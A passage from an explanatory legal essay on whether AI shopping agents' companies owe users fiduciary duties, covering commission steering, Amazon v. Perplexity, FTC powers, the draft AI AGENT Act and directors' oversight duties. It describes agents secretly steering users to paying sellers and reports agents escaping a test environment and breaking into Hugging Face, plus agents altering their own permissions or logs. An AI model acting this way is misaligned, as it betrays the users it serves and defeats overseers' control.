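- to get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The rule on data is the strictest because it applies even when the user suffers no harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule that a lawyer may not trade stocks on a client's information, even if the client loses nothing. The rule on steering is more lenient, since it applies only when the user's interests suffer materially. Overpaying by $25 on a $425 item might not count as material harm, although the same overpayment across 40,000 purchases surely should.

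One proposal would limit the duty to tasks the user has delegated. It follows the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs workplace pensions and makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. An employer that manages a pension plan's investments must do so loyally, but can consider its own interests when deciding whether to offer a pension. Similarly, the company behind a shopping agent would owe loyalty while the agent compared sellers, but not when setting its subscription price.

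This limit is hard to apply to commission deals, because the company signs the deal before any particular user has delegated anything, yet the deal can affect every later purchase. The limit will protect users only if a court examining a purchase can also consider the earlier deal. Training raises the same problem, because a preference the developer trained into a model last year may determine a purchase today.

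Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to begin with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so the buyer in the $450 case might have to wait for protection. They think legislation is necessary because courts are unlikely to impose the duty themselves. Agency law requires the principal to control the agent, and users don't control the companies behind their AI agents.

Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks courts could start imposing fiduciary duties now. Judges have long found fiduciary relationships in new settings by examining the facts, and Marks would have the deployer owe duties within the scope of what its system in effect undertook to do. Lange reaches a similar conclusion because companies design their assistants to invite reliance. Neither argument requires the user to have control, so both answer the objection from agency law. But companies will be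 uncertain about what they owe until courts have decided enough cases, and few cases will reach judgment if each user's loss is $25.

Lange's account also covers different agents. Lange judges whether a company has undertaken to act for the user by what the system is for, how much personal information and customization it invites, and how long the company intends people to use it. A companion app that never spends money could easily qualify, while an agent that someone uses once to book a $2,000 trip might not. Genasci Smith and colleagues would reach the opposite result in both cases because their duty depends on delegated authority. Delegated authority seems the better test for self-dealing in purchases, since a single booking is enough for the company to favor its partner.

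Once the relationship qualifies, Lange's companies owe duties of loyalty, care, good faith, and candor. Good faith restricts the purposes for which a company may change its system, and candor requires it to tell users about important changes. Suppose a shopping agent has ranked offers by price for a year, and its developer then updates it to favor sellers that pay commissions. Candor would require advance notice. Good faith might forbid the update even with notice, if its only purpose was to make money from users who had come to rely on the old rankings.

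Lange also gives the clearest answer to the problem of shared control, which is that whoever controls a decision owes the duties that apply to it. A company that sets the training objectives must set them loyally, and a company that monitors the system must do so carefully. Lange leaves aside models that users download and run themselves, because the original developer may no longer control them.

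Users still have to find out who controlled what. Cheong and colleagues suggest that courts shift the burden of proof to defendants who hold the evidence, or impose strict liability for certain harms. For instance, a court could presume that the company whose name is on the product was responsible, and leave it to recover the damages from its suppliers. Unlike the user, that company has contracts with the suppliers and can demand their logs.

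Greenwood's survey of consumer terms showed that companies are not volunteering for any of this. Marks and Lange both argue that companies shouldn't be able to use standard terms to disclaim a duty that their product's design has created. But Cheong and colleagues urge companies to say prominently that their agents are not fiduciaries, as financial advisers do when acting only as brokers. A prominent disclaimer would correct a common misunderstanding, but it might also persuade a court that no user could reasonably have expected loyalty. It would help people choose between agents only if some competitor offered one without the disclaimer.

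### Duties to users and duties to stockholders

Before AI agents existed, Balkin proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries," with duties to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of companies such as Facebook already owe loyalty to stockholders. Directors can't fully serve both groups if the company makes money by collecting data and selling users' attention. Khan and Pozen expected a serious duty to users would put directors in an impossible position and a mild one would change little. They also feared the proposal would distract lawmakers from more basic reforms, such as breaking up dominant companies.

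Balkin answered the legal part of this objection by pointing out that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would no more betray the stockholders than obeying pollution laws does. Delaware's Court of Chancery affirmed the general principle in a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, which sometimes override duties to stockholders.

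These replies show that the duties can coexist legally, but a company that gets most of its revenue from sellers will still look for whatever favoritism the law fails to forbid. Cheong and colleagues think AI agents are a better case for fiduciary duties than the platforms Khan and Pozen discussed, because users give an agent a specific task, which they rarely do with a social network. It is easier to decide whether an agent served a user who wanted the cheapest flight than whether a news feed served two billion people. Users can also pay for an agent directly, although charging a subscription doesn't stop a company from taking commissions as well.

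Lange accepts part of the criticism by limiting the duty to particular relationships and presenting it as a supplement to regulation and competition policy. That reduces the danger that the duty will distract from those measures, at least if lawmakers also treat it as a supplement.

### The law in 2026

The most important American court decision so far on AI shopping agents concerns access to a store, not loyalty. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity did not label the Assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them, so Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop.

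The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled that order on August 4, 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the court held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as the federal anti-hacking law and its California counterpart require. The court reasoned that the user had accessed them, using the Assistant as a tool. The federal law applies to "whoever" gains access, which the court took to mean a person, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court was also reluctant to read a criminal law in a way that might make ordinary shoppers accomplices.

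Perplexity argued that the Assistant has no intent beyond the user's instructions. If courts accepted that argument in every context, a user whose agent overpaid would in effect be solely responsible for the loss. But Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, and whether different evidence about Perplexity's control would change the result. Amazon offered evidence that the Assistant might not find shoppers the best price, but only to show that Amazon would lose customers' goodwill. The court considered this evidence weak and had no reason to decide what Perplexity owed its users.

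The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision leaves companies very unsure when they are responsible for what their agents do (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the trial court, according to Everything-PR, so even the question of access isn't finally settled.

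The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe several cases from 2024 about exaggerated claims for AI products, including DoNotPay's supposed AI lawyer, but none about an agent's divided loyalty. Secret steering could plausibly count as deceptive if the company had advertised the agent as working for the user. It could also count as unfair if it caused substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A $25 loss is small, but the FTC can treat small losses to many people as a substantial injury, and users can't avoid a deal they don't know about.

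The FTC's main weakness is in recovering money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency can't use its most direct route to federal court to make a company give back its gains. The FTC usually has to complete a longer administrative case first or show that the company broke a specific rule. Without such a rule, a company caught steering users for the first time might only have to stop.

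The AI AGENT Act, a bill in Congress, would require large online platforms to let in the agents users choose and the companies offering those agents to register with the FTC, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises in a summary of the draft that agents will act with a "duty of loyalty" to their users. The list of duties in the June draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), is less clear. It forbids an agent to manage a user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user," but it defines that agent as software, and in the $450 purchase the benefit went to the company. The draft would probably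 still cover the purchase, because it also forbids foreseeable harm to users and conduct that conflicts with their reasonable expectations. Congress could easily remove the doubt by adding the company and its partners to the sentence about benefits.

The draft requires the company to take reasonable measures to keep its agents within the rules and makes it responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. That wording suits thousands of small overpayments better than one disastrous purchase. The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule and count each affected user separately when setting a fine. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation, so steering 10,000 users could in theory cost a company over $500 million. Actual fines would probably be far lower, but even a small fraction of the maximum would exceed the commissions earned from steering.

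Users could not waive these duties by contract or "by any form of user consent," which is stricter than Delaware's rules on cleansing. This defeats consent clauses buried in terms of service, but its effect is less clear when a user knows about the commission and still asks for the developer's product. The sensible reading is that an agent that follows her request isn't harming her or defying her expectations, so she has nothing to waive.

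The draft would also give users the right to see an agent's records on request, a useful counterpart to a stockholder's right to inspect documents. The right covers only records of "actions taken on the user's behalf." Those would show the $450 purchase and perhaps the search that found the $425 offer, but not necessarily the company's deal with the seller.

Independent bodies could certify agents, and certification would create a presumption that the agent complied. A certifier would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from any one agent company or large platform, but one that earned 45% of its revenue from a single developer would still have a strong reason to please that developer.

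Davis Wright Tremaine identifies two larger gaps. The bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, and it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, which is how Perplexity's Assistant works. Some of the technical groundwork the draft depends on also doesn't exist yet, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. The draft tells NIST, the government's standards institute, to find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and authority, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it doesn't require registered companies to adopt the results.

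### Directors' duty of oversight

Corporate law already gives directors some responsibility for what the company's employees do. The leading case, *In re Caremark* (1996), concerned a health care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor Allen approved a settlement that gave the stockholders very little, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting legal violations to them.

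The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Because either failure amounts to bad faith, the court treated it as a breach of loyalty, which a company's charter can't excuse. Allen had called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win, since directors who honestly tried aren't liable just because their system was ineffective.

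Plaintiffs have done somewhat better since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. A stockholder used the right to inspect company records and found that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the most important legal risk for a company that makes only ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

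Whether directors are liable for what their company's AI agents do depends largely on whether the agents break the law or only lose the company money. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because courts leave judgments about business risk to boards. A board whose purchasing agent overpays its developer by $3,000 a year is similarly safe. Directors are more exposed if an agent breaks the law. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. A board that gives agents similar abilities and never asks how anyone would learn of a break-in is in a position a little like that of Blue Bell's board.

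Directors can't read all the logs, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day will take about 900,000 between quarterly meetings. A workable report might show how many purchases matched the register of interests, how many planted bad purchases the reviewers missed, and whether any agent had tried to change its permissions or logs. The board would then have to respond to any problems it showed, since ignoring a report can be a worse breach than receiving a poor one.

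Directors of companies that sell agents currently have less to fear from an oversight claim over steering, because it isn't clear that steering users toward a partner is illegal. The AI AGENT Act would change this. If the law required agents to be loyal, directors who made no effort to check whether their agents complied could be disloyal to their own stockholders. That strengthens Balkin's reply to Khan and Pozen, since protecting users would become part of what directors owe stockholders. But any damages would go to the company, so users who had overpaid would still depend on the FTC or their own lawsuits.
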